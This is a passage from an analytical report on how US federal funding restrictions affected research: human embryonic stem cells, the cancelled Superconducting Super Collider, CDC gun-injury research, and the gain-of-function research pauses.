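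The compromise restricted research, but it also led to the first federal grants for work on human embryonic stem cells. By 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on this work, out of about $550 million for stem cells of all kinds. By 2008 spending on human embryonic stem cells had risen to $88 million.

President Obama removed the 2001 cut-off on 9 March 2009, which allowed NIH to fund work on newer lines if they met its ethical conditions. Two days later the rider became law again as part of that year's spending act. NIH still could not pay scientists to derive a new line, so they needed another sponsor for that work.

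| Period | Federal money for deriving lines | Federal money for using lines |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to January 1999 | Forbidden | Legally unclear, and NIH paid for none |
| January 1999 to August 2001 | Forbidden | Allowed by Rabb's opinion, but NIH made no grants |
| August 2001 to March 2009 | Forbidden | Only for lines that existed on 9 August 2001 |
| Since March 2009 | Forbidden | For any line on NIH's approved list, apart from 17 days in 2010 |

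### Sherley v. Sebelius

The gap in 2010 came from a lawsuit by James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, which come from tissue such as blood and can form only a limited range of cell types. They sued the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, to stop the Obama administration's grants. They could bring the case because they competed with embryonic stem cell researchers for NIH money.

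The rider bars money for research in which embryos are destroyed, and the dispute was about the meaning of "research". Sherley and Deisher argued that deriving a line and using it are parts of the same research, so federal money could support neither. The government argued that each project counts separately, and that a project that starts with an existing line destroys no embryos. On 23 August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth decided that Sherley and Deisher were likely to win and blocked the funding until the case was over. His order was stricter than Bush's policy because it also covered the oldest lines. NIH stopped considering new grants and told scientists in its own laboratories to end their experiments.

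An appeals court suspended the order on 9 September and lifted it in April 2011, by two votes to one. The majority found the rider's wording ambiguous and NIH's reading reasonable, partly because the rider uses the present tense. They also noted that Congress had kept renewing the rider knowing how NIH interpreted it. Lamberth then ruled for the government, the appeals court upheld his ruling in August 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

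In the fourteen years after Rabb's opinion, a scientist starting a career on these cells could not be sure that federal grants would last, even when NIH was willing to make them. The outcome of the case limited the rider to a small part of the field, since many more laboratories use cell lines than derive them.

### Keeping the money apart

NIH money is hard to confine to a single experiment. A lab may have bought its microscope with NIH money and may use it to pay a technician, and part of each grant goes towards the cost of the building. A biologist who used any of these to study a cell line that NIH could not fund would be spending federal money on forbidden work.

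Furman and colleagues report that under Bush's policy, researchers who had federal money for approved lines and private money for other lines had to run two physically and organisationally separate laboratories. Several Harvard scientists did so. They needed two sets of equipment and had to track which source paid for salaries and supplies. The burden has probably been lighter since 2009, because NIH has approved many more lines, but laboratories must still keep federal money out of derivation and out of work on unapproved lines.

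Much of this cost is fixed. A second incubator costs about the same for a team of four as for a team of forty, and a university with rich donors can pay for a second laboratory. So although the rule applied to everyone, it probably did the most damage to small teams and less wealthy universities.

### How far American research fell behind

The main studies of this episode measure the effects of the August 2001 policy by comparing what American scientists published with what would have been expected under looser rules. They cannot isolate the effects of the rider, which was already in force when Thomson made his discovery. They also do not measure a cut in the ordinary sense, because federal spending on these cells rose from zero after 2001.

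Furman and colleagues started from 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, which NIH had listed as important in June 2001. They counted the articles that cited these papers each year up to 2007, separating those by scientists based in the United States from those by scientists elsewhere. For comparison, they did the same with 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also grew out of an American breakthrough in 1998 and had excited biologists about as much, but its federal funding had no special restrictions. If American scientists fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

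After the policy, American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below its expected level, according to the main estimate. The gap was widest in 2002 and 2003, at about 59%, and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Over the whole period, output fell by about a third at the 25 leading research universities, which had almost fully recovered within a few years, and by 46% at other American institutions, which recovered only in part. Articles that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001, but the policy had no further effect on them. Scientists with a wealthy employer or a partner abroad could evidently work around the policy.

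Most of the fall in American output in 2001 must have had a cause earlier than Bush's policy. Output that year was about half the expected level, but Bush announced the policy in August, and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach print. They suggest that the disputed election of 2000 and the hold on NIH's first grants had left scientists unsure whether they would ever get federal money. If so, the threat of a restriction caused some of the fall before the restriction existed. Patents are another possible cause. The University of Wisconsin's patent foundation held rights over the cells in the United States but not abroad, and it received a patent on the human cells in March 2001.

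A second study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), reached a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers searched a large database for every stem cell article published between 1980 and 2010. They found 79,939, of which 1,847 were about human embryonic cells, and compared them with 13,813 articles on RNA interference. They then checked which countries the article authors worked in.

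| Authors based in | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

All three columns begin in 1998 or 1999 and end in 2010. American scientists had at least as large a share of the embryonic work as of the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research, although they too found that the United States lagged in the early years.

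The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 articles on human embryonic stem cells worldwide in the five years after Thomson's paper. The core papers in the study by Furman and colleagues drew about 32 citations each per year, or roughly 500 in all, so most of the articles citing them must have been reviews or have covered other subjects, such as animal cells. Furman and colleagues were therefore measuring how quickly American scientists took up the new discoveries in general, while Vakili and colleagues were measuring work on the cells themselves. Most of that work came after 2003, when the American recovery was beginning, so a shortfall in 2002 hardly affects their total, which runs to 2010.

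Neither study shows that the policy slowed the field much worldwide. If Americans would otherwise have done a third of the world's work, a 35% to 40% shortfall in American work would reduce the world total by about an eighth, before counting any extra work abroad. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in worldwide stem cell output relative to RNA interference.

The figures for restrictive countries allow a rare comparison of defunding with prohibition. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as restrictive, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Most of the ten made at least some of the research illegal. The group's share of the embryonic work was less than half its share of the other two fields. The United States, which withheld money but allowed the research, lost no share over the same period. Public opinion may explain part of the difference, since a country that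 outlaws this research probably also has fewer scientists who want to do it. Still, the gap is large, and it is what one would expect if scientists can use private money to get around a funding rule but not a criminal law.

Derivation research gives the closest measure of the rider's own effect, because derivation is what the rider bars from federal funding. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Moon and Cho found that the American contribution to derivation research was about 6% lower than to the field as a whole. Countries with flexible rules gained ground in derivation, especially from 2002 to 2005. But this measure also reflects Bush's cut-off, which made new lines less useful to Americans who depended on NIH. Derivation also accounted for less than a tenth of the articles on these cells.

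### Who replaced the money

Companies and donors were the first to provide other funding. Geron kept funding Thomson after 2001. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, which had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The institute later received a five-year, $25 million grant from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Stanford and several other institutions each obtained pledges of more than $10 million. Precise totals are hard to find, but Furman and colleagues think private money roughly equalled public money in the years after the policy.

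Companies could also stop funding the research. In 2010 Geron began the first clinical trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells, for people with spinal cord injuries. It stopped the trial a year later to save money.

States acted more slowly but had more money. In November 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research over about ten years, with priority for work that the federal government would not fund. Lawsuits then held up most of the money until 2007. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin also approved funding, and in December 2005 New Jersey became the first state to pay for research projects. Other states restricted the research. Louisiana banned the destruction of embryos for any purpose and gave them a form of legal personhood.

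The state money changed where Americans did the research. Vakili and colleagues compared five states that started funding in 2005 or 2006 with two that started a year or two later and with the states that never did. Output followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007, then rose sharply in the early group and fell in the states without funding. In the late group, it dipped and then recovered once state funding began. California ended up with 30% of American articles on these cells and Massachusetts with 12%. Both states were already strong in biology, which must account for some of their lead but does not explain why the groups diverged when they did.

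State money cannot have started the national recovery, however, because output began to rise in 2004, when almost none of it had reached a laboratory. Private donors and foreign partners are more likely explanations for the early growth.

Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for the field in the hope of gaining a lead, rather than to replace American money. In interviews cited by Vakili and colleagues, people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as a real chance for their own countries. Almost 30% of American articles on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, and these co-authors worked in countries with flexible policies 3.9 times as often as in countries with restrictive ones. For articles on other stem cells and RNA interference, the ratio was only 1.5.

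Some commentators went further and claimed that Bush's policy had increased total funding for embryonic stem cell research. In 2006 a San Francisco business newspaper suggested that Bush might be the field's best friend. The figures give the claim some support. States provided about $250 million in 2007, and NIH spent $88 million in 2008. Without the restriction, NIH would have had to spend nearly $340 million a year on these cells to match that total. This seems unlikely for such a young field, given that NIH was spending $400 million on all depression research.

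But less than $250 million reached the laboratories. Only a limited part of the state money had become research grants by 2007, and some of it paid for buildings or for work on other kinds of stem cell. The claim also fails for 2001 to 2004, when the states contributed almost nothing and the gap in American research was widest. The restriction probably did raise the field's total budget, but only after about 2007, and by then some scientists had left or chosen other subjects.

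The states had unusual reasons to fund the research. Patients' groups campaigned for possible treatments for diabetes, paralysis and Parkinson's disease, and state politicians hoped for new companies and jobs. The federal restriction gave both groups publicity and an opponent. Supporters of a field without patients or a prospect of local jobs would find it much harder to persuade voters to borrow $3 billion.

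### Reprogrammed cells and the pause of 2026

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and a colleague at Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 both Yamanaka's group and Thomson's reported doing the same with human cells. Biologists call these cells induced pluripotent stem cells. Making them does not require creating or destroying an embryo, so the rider does not stop NIH from funding the work.

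Supporters of the restriction could argue that it encouraged scientists to find a better method. This may be partly true, since Japan also had strict rules on human embryos and avoiding embryos would spare researchers much trouble. But Yamanaka chose the genes to test from those that are important in mouse embryonic stem cells, and researchers judged the new cells by how closely they resembled embryonic ones. If governments had stopped all embryonic stem cell research in 2001, scientists might have taken longer to find the substitute.

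The new cells also made a funding restriction less of an obstacle to research. In 2001 a scientist who wanted human cells that could form any tissue had to use a line from an embryo. Today many can use reprogrammed cells instead. NIH funding for embryonic stem cells has been roughly level since 2019, while its funding for reprogrammed cells has steadily increased.

On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing applications to add lines to its approved list, citing this trend (NIH, 2026). Laboratories had been submitting fewer applications, and NIH had added no lines since December 2023. Grant holders may keep using the 503 lines already on the list, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to diseases. NIH also asked scientists which research requires embryonic cells and where other methods could replace them. The same month, NIH ended its support for research that uses human fetal tissue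 and said it would review embryonic stem cells next.

Scientific societies objected to the pause. A federation of American biology societies called for NIH to lift it (Randolph 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which has almost 5,000 members, saw no scientific or ethical basis for relying less on embryonic cells and warned that the pause could disrupt clinical research on neurological and metabolic diseases (*Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*). NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the pause temporary.

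A freeze at 503 lines should do much less harm than Bush's freeze at about 60, particularly now that many laboratories have a substitute. The effects would be greater if NIH also stopped funding work on the existing lines. The rider does not require NIH to do that, and *Sherley v. Sebelius* would not prevent it, because the courts decided only that NIH was allowed to fund the research.

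## Cancelling one machine: the Superconducting Super Collider, 1993

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a particle accelerator, in October 1993, when it was about a fifth complete. Particle physicists use accelerators to smash particles together and study what matter is made of, and the most powerful ones cost so much that the world may build only one in a generation. When the SSC lost its sponsor, every experiment planned for it stopped at once. Embryo researchers who lost federal money, by contrast, could look for another sponsor, because their experiments were cheap enough for a company, a donor or a state to fund.

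Even a partial funding cut can prevent a large accelerator from being completed. In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, Rezendes (1993) described two projections by the SSC's laboratory. With $650 million a year from the federal government, the machine would open 18 months late and cost $570 million more. With $550 million a year, 15% less, it would never open, because inflation and overheads would eventually use up most of the money. An Energy Department official, however, thought managers could have rearranged some of the work to fit the smaller budget.

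Congress also votes on construction money every year. If a project takes ten years and has a 90% chance of surviving each vote, independently of the others, its chance of completion is about 35%.

### The planned machine

The SSC's main ring was to run for 87 km under farmland around Waxahachie, Texas, south of Dallas. Four smaller accelerators would bring protons up to speed in stages and send them round the ring in two beams travelling in opposite directions. About 10,000 superconducting magnets, cooled almost to absolute zero, would steer and focus the beams. Protons in each beam would reach 20 trillion electron volts (TeV), so head-on collisions would have an energy of 40 TeV. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) puts that at more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron, the collider at Fermilab in Illinois.

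The main target was the Higgs boson. According to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their forces, other particles get their mass from a field that also produces the Higgs. The theory did not predict how heavy the Higgs would be, so nobody knew how much energy it would take to make one. A proton's energy is also divided among the quarks and gluons inside it, so only about a tenth of the energy of a proton collision is available to make new particles. Physicists believed that 40 TeV was enough to reveal either the Higgs or whatever gave particles mass instead. They called this the "no lose" theorem, according to Hsu's article about Harvard's physicists, *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*.

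Politics also influenced the choice of energy. In 1983 physicists at CERN, a laboratory near Geneva run jointly by European governments, discovered two important particles before the Americans could. The Reagan administration wanted a machine that would restore American leadership, and to get it American physicists agreed to abandon Isabelle, a smaller collider already under construction in New York. By 1984 CERN was planning a proton collider of at least 14 TeV, which became the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Riordan argues that a 20 TeV American machine would have been too close to it in energy, and that 40 TeV was mainly a political choice that physicists presented as a scientific necessity. When Wolfgang Panofsky, a former director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, suggested settling for 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, a panel of physicists unanimously backed 40 TeV.

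### Rising costs and missing partners

President Reagan approved the SSC in January 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion, or $5.3 billion with the detectors that would record the collisions. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), the estimate reached $5.9 billion in 1989 and about $8.3 billion in 1991. By mid-1993 it was over $11 billion, and the planned completion date had slipped from 1996 to the end of 2002.

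Part of the increase came from an engineering change. New calculations showed that the beams would lose more protons than expected, so the designers widened the opening in the magnets. The redesign cost about $2 billion, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013).

The rise after January 1991, from $8.25 billion to $11 billion, had different causes. The Energy Department had left about $1.2 billion out of its estimate, including nearly half the cost of the detectors. The Clinton administration then proposed to spend less each year and build more slowly, which would add at least $1.6 billion to the total. Together these account for the whole increase, which opponents in Congress then used as a reason to cancel the project.

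Construction would probably overrun as well. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the main construction contractor was 51% over budget and 19% behind schedule, though the Energy Department replied that it was too early to project such trends. The association of universities that managed the project was supposed to have a system for comparing spending with progress. The association didn't produce its first monthly report until December 1992, nearly four years after winning the contract, and the figures were still unreliable the following summer.

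Some participants doubted that the cost was decisive. Thomas Kirk, a deputy director of the SSC laboratory during the shutdown, pointed out at a panel discussion reported by Raddick that other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still received enough money to finish. The LHC's estimated cost also grew later, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009.

Foreign money might have reassured Congress. The Energy Department wanted $1.7 billion from other countries, including $1.355 billion from Japan. By late 1992 it had received about $15 million, all of it in labour, equipment and materials, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to Super Collider*.

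The United States had made the project unattractive to partners. In 1982 the other G7 members favoured a worldwide programme of large physics facilities (Europhysics News, 1994), but the Reagan administration chose a national project and asked other countries for contributions only after approving it. The Energy Department also rejected a site on the Canadian border and would not guarantee South Korea a chance to bid for magnet contracts. European governments, meanwhile, were committed to CERN.

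Japan was the best hope, but neither Reagan nor Bush asked its leaders directly, and disputes over trade complicated the talks. In early 1993 the new energy secretary wanted President Clinton to write to Japan's prime minister and ask for $1 billion. Clinton's aides advised against it because the letter might suggest that Washington cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia, according to a memo that Riordan quotes.

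### The votes in Congress

In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 in favor of building the collider. Three years later it voted 232 to 181 to end the project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992), but the Senate saved it. In June 1993 the House voted against the project again, 280 to 150, and in September the Senate voted 57 to 42 to keep it.

Negotiators from the two chambers then put the full $640 million for the year into the final bill. On 19 October the House sent the bill back by 282 votes to 143, with instructions to terminate the project, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in *Back to the Precipice* (1993). Two days later the negotiators agreed to use the $640 million to close the project down. A majority of senators had wanted the collider, but its funding needed approval from both chambers every year, so a majority in either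 one could end it.

Most opponents mainly wanted to save money, and few attacked the physics. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the campaign against the SSC, called it "good science" but said the country could not afford it. According to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), members wanted to show voters that they were serious about the federal deficit. The SSC's funding for the year was about 0.2% of the deficit, which was then around $300 billion. But the project was large enough for voters to notice and employed too few people to protect it. The space station had many of the same problems but survived, with far more jobs spread across the country. Of the 113 newly elected members who voted, 81 opposed the collider. Over 60% of the longer-serving members also opposed it, so the new members did not decide the result.

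Physicists also disagreed about the SSC. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids and liquids, was among those who feared that it would take money from other research. But according to *October 1993*, a short history from the American Physical Society, the cancellation brought no increase in funding for other areas of physics.

### What American physics lost

By the time the project was cancelled, the federal government had spent $1.6 billion on it and Texas had spent $409 million. This paid for more than 23 km of tunnel, 17 access shafts, some laboratory buildings and prototype magnets, but not a working collider. The total would come to about $2.6 billion if the Energy Department used all of the shutdown money.

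The project employed about 2,000 people in and around Dallas, some 200 of them scientists. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) predicted that the cancellation would affect about 15,000 jobs nationwide. A 1994 survey by the magazine Science, cited in Scientific American, found that about half of the SSC's scientists had left physics. That is perhaps 100 people from a field of a few thousand, and some of them became financial analysts.

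Many more physicists lost the experiment they had been planning. Over 1,500 scientists had joined the two groups designing the large detectors. A consortium of three Boston-area universities was less than three weeks from mass-producing detector parts when the project ended. Hsu reports that Harvard laid off two engineers, but that most of its professors could return to other research. Younger physicists were more vulnerable because the cancellation also reduced the number of future jobs.

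Some of this damage began before the final vote. The Scientist's *Erosion Of Congressional Support For Supercollider Frustrates, Angers Nation's High-Energy Physicists* reported that yearly funding fights threatened recruitment at every level, from students up. Some early- and mid-career physicists were already considering moving to other laboratories because they did not want to wait until the next century to begin experiments.

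The rest of American particle physics gained little from the money freed by the SSC's cancellation. A government panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell found that the buying power of the Energy Department's operating and equipment budgets for the field had fallen by about 20% between 1990 and 1995. The cancellation cannot explain all of that decline, since much of the period came before it. AIP's *Funding Scenarios* (1994) reports that the panel asked for an extra $50 million a year for three years. A House committee proposed an extra $25 million for 1995, about 4% of what the SSC would have received in 1994.

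Expertise in building accelerators may have declined too. In 1993, 3.4% of the American Physical Society's members belonged to its division for particle beams. Twenty years later the share was 2.3%, and the division had 361 fewer members, though retirements and changing interests could account for part of the decline.

American physicists kept their lead at first. Drell's panel thought upgraded machines at home could preserve it for another ten to fifteen years if their budgets held, but it also recommended joining the LHC. With the SSC gone, the LHC was the only proposed high-energy proton collider, and physicists who wanted to work at the highest energies would eventually have to go to Geneva.

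### Who could pay for a replacement

Finishing the SSC would have cost about another $9 billion, and no private funder stepped in. A company could not have earned the money back, because physicists would have published the collider's results for anyone to use. (Companies that build expensive AI data centres, by contrast, expect to sell what the machines produce.) Contractors lobbied hard for the SSC because they wanted the government's orders, but they had no reason to pay for the machine themselves.

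Donors could not easily have done it either. In late 2025 CERN announced €860 million (about $1 billion) in private pledges towards the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the LHC. These were the first private pledges for one of CERN's flagship projects. Physics World puts the collider's cost at about $18 billion, so the pledges would cover roughly 6%, and CERN's member governments will probably have to provide at least two-thirds.

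European governments could afford the LHC partly because CERN already had a 27 km tunnel, dug for an earlier collider, and a staff who had built several accelerators together. Riordan and two fellow historians estimate that starting from an empty site in Texas added about $2 billion to the SSC's cost.

CERN's members also share its costs in proportion to the size of their economies. Their representatives meet in a council that usually decides by consensus, so the LHC did not face a yearly vote in one parliament. *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà 1995) records that the council first approved the LHC in December 1994. The council gave the full design its final approval in 1996, after Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States had promised contributions. It also handled the project's large overrun in 2001.

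The LHC cost nearly $10 billion, including labour and contributions in kind. More than 20 governments shared this cost, which was not much less than Congress had refused to pay almost alone for the SSC, although inflation had made each dollar worth less by then. Some of the money came from the United States. According to the American Physical Society's history, the LHC benefited most from the cancellation, because American physicists successfully lobbied for a larger role in it.

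### How much time physics lost

The LHC produced its first collisions in November 2009, and its physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs a little over two and a half years later, in July 2012. Estimating the delay requires guessing when the SSC would have started and how quickly it would have found the Higgs. Its beams would have been more energetic than the LHC's but less intense, and John Gunion, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, calculated that it would have produced about half as many Higgs bosons as the LHC. The table therefore shows how much earlier the discovery would have come if the SSC's search had taken as long as the LHC's, and if it had taken twice as long.

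| SSC starts work | Search as fast as the LHC's | Search takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 (plan of 1991) | 10 years earlier | 7 years earlier |
| End of 2002 (plan of 1993) | 7 years earlier | 4 years earlier |
| End of 2005 (three more years of delay) | 4 years earlier | 1 year earlier |

The claim that the cancellation set physics back 10 to 15 years holds only if the SSC would have opened between about 1995 and 1999 and worked properly from the start. That is optimistic for a project whose completion date had slipped by six years with over 80% of the work still to do. New colliders also break down. A magnet failure stopped the LHC in September 2008, shortly after it was first switched on, and delayed its first collisions by more than a year. A delay of four to seven years seems more likely, and even that estimate depends on Congress funding the SSC to completion.

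Riordan thinks a smaller American collider, perhaps a billion-dollar extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs long before 2012. The LHC found it while running at about half its design energy, which supports the argument. If Riordan is right, the decision in the 1980s to build such a large machine may have caused as much delay as the vote in 1993. The physicists who made that decision could not have known that the Higgs was light enough for a smaller collider to find.

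The search for the Higgs moved to Europe, where many Americans took part in it, and finished some years late. Research at higher energies mostly stopped. The LHC's design limits its collisions to 16 TeV, and no machine has come near the SSC's planned 40 TeV. If the SSC had opened at the end of 2002, physicists would now have more than twenty years of results from that range, but nobody knows whether they would have found new particles. The first stage of the Future Circular Collider would not answer that question, because it would collide electrons with positrons at much lower energies to study the Higgs and other known particles more precisely.

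## Funding stops on firearm, virus and mRNA vaccine research

Opponents of federally funded research on gun injuries, altered viruses and mRNA vaccines objected to the research itself or to what others might do with the results, whereas most members of Congress who voted against the Super Collider did not object to its physics. Stopping funding because of such objections is closer to deliberately slowing a field than a budget cut is. But the virus research was the only work of the three that officials said they wanted to stop regardless of who paid for it.

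### The 1996 rider on gun research

By the 1990s researchers were finding correlations between access to guns and gun violence, as Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) recounts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, funded some gun research. In 1996 the National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies for gun owners, persuaded Congress to add a rider to the CDC's injury-prevention funding. Jay Dickey, who also co-wrote the embryo rider, wrote the text, which forbids using the money "to advocate or promote gun control" (quoted in the Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence*).

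Congress also cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million a year, exactly what the agency had been spending on gun research, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2018). The CDC was still allowed to study gun injuries with the rest of its budget, as long as it did not campaign for gun control, but it generally avoided the subject for the next two decades.

Supporters of the rider say that Congress never banned research. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, argues that the CDC and its grant recipients had openly campaigned for gun control for more than a decade, and that gun misuse is a matter for criminal justice, not disease control. If they had campaigned, a rule against advocacy was a fairly mild response, but that would not explain why Congress also removed the whole research budget.

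Officials had good reasons to stay further from the subject than the text required. They had to approve a study before anyone knew its results, and a finding that guns in the home raise the risk of death might look like promoting gun control once a campaigner quoted it. The cut had also shown them that Congress could take away their funding. By 2018 the CDC was receiving more than $658 million for injury prevention, over 73% of it set aside for the opioid problem, according to Good Morning America. That left roughly $175 million for all other injuries. An official who approved one small gun study would have put some of that money at risk and gained very little if the study went well.

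A careful legal reading of the rider could not remove this risk, because Congress can cut a lawful programme as easily as an unlawful one. The CDC now takes the rider to cover only political action and other attempts to influence particular gun laws, according to a statement quoted in Gun Owners of America's *Stop Funding Anti Gun Research*, a campaign page that opposes the funding. On that reading, nearly all research on gun injuries is lawful. With the embryo rider, the wording was the main obstacle, so one opinion from the health department's chief lawyer was enough to open part of the field.

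In 2011 Congress extended the gun rider to NIH and other health agencies. Congress's Joint Economic Committee describes a chilling effect that greatly reduced the amount of research. The $2.6 million understates the loss because, as with the Mansfield Amendment, it leaves out the studies that nobody proposed.

### How the money for gun research came back

In March 2018 Congress tried to reassure the CDC by noting, in the explanatory statement published with the spending law, that the health secretary had said the agency had the authority to study the causes of gun violence. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) cites this statement. Such statements are generally not binding, and the rider stayed in force. Stephanie Murphy, a Democratic congresswoman from Florida, said the new line essentially repealed the old restriction, but researchers who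 spoke to PolitiFact thought her claim went too far.

Even with permission, the CDC still needed a sign that Congress would tolerate actual grants. *House Subcommittee Holds First Gun Injury Prevention Hearing in Over 20 Years* (Rasouli) reports that in March 2019 the House subcommittee that writes the health department's budget held its first hearing on preventing gun injuries since 1996. The House then passed a 2020 spending bill with $25 million for CDC research on preventing firearm injuries and deaths. The bill also set aside $25 million for behavioural research at NIH, without expressly mentioning firearms. These amounts were only the House's proposal, but the final spending bill in December 2019 did include money for gun research.

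The House bill that included money for gun research also repeated Dickey's words about advocacy, which officials had treated for more than twenty years as a reason to avoid such research. This suggests the wording mattered less than what officials thought Congress wanted. A legislature can apparently keep a field out of an agency for decades with an ambiguous sentence and a small budget cut, and it can reopen the field without deleting the sentence. The money still depends on a yearly vote, and Gun Owners of America wants Congress to end or further restrict the funding.

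### The pause on virus research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other biological agent a new or stronger ability. Scientists use it to study how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Critics fear that an accident or theft could release an agent more dangerous than any found in nature.

In 2014 a series of safety failures at U.S. government laboratories made officials reconsider whether the benefits of gain-of-function research were worth the risk. On 17 October the White House announced a funding pause, and NIH issued its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) the same day. The pause applied to projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It did not cover work on naturally occurring viruses, computer modelling or routine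 monitoring of influenza, according to official answers from the U.S. government (2014).

NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. It wrote to the scientists in charge to ask whether the description fitted their work, so the number could still change. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by stating in writing that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

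Contracts and grants again gave officials different powers. The government stopped the affected work it was buying under contract, but it asked grant holders to pause voluntarily. But in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), NIH described the pause as covering continuation funding as well as new awards. A grant holder who refused to stop would therefore probably have run out of money at the next yearly renewal.

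Officials planned a year-long review. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government, would recommend a policy, and the National Research Council would hold two public meetings to inform the policy. But the pause lasted 38 months, until 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for deciding which proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic viruses and other pathogens to fund.

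Eighteen projects is a very small part of American biology, so the pause cannot have had much effect on virology as a whole. But three years was a long time for the laboratories concerned. Even the short gaps that Tham and colleagues studied had driven people out, and a doctoral student whose thesis depended on a paused project could hardly have waited three years.

### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). He accused the Biden administration of overseeing dangerous research too loosely and of approving grants for work in China. The order directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in other countries without adequate oversight. Within the United States, agencies were to suspend such funding until the government had a new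 policy.

Within two days, NIH stopped accepting applications for research that met the order's definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH also told all its award holders to check all their projects by 30 June.

Officials at the agency then disagreed over how strictly to apply the definition. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its institute for infectious diseases listed the projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, considered this improper and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. In the Navy's physics programme in 1970, superiors had likewise rejected many more projects than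 the officers who ran them had. Memoli had a reasonable case if he thought that one overlooked project could start an epidemic, since a pause, unlike an epidemic, can be reversed. But his order also took funding from projects that the specialists who examined them had judged not to be dangerous.

NIH suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease and relied partly on reporting in *Science*. The group describes these projects as basic science. The 2014 pause would not have affected them, because it covered only three kinds of virus and tuberculosis is bacterial. Memoli also sent the White House a list of 172 more awards that NIH might suspend.

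Scientists objected, though some also wanted better oversight. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, saw promising steps against misuse but also a threat to research needed for the next pandemic (NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*). In July 2025 the microbiologists' society ASM (2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, warning that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests for infectious diseases.

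### A late and broad policy

The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the new policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, described the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy prohibits federal funding for this research, but it states in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute.

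Under the policy, agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. One of those outcomes is making an agent easier to spread. Research that could potentially lead to such an outcome may be funded only after a new independent body reviews it. "Potentially" here means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Scientists must therefore decide in advance whether a risk is substantial, merely non-trivial or too small to count, and the policy gives no numerical thresholds.

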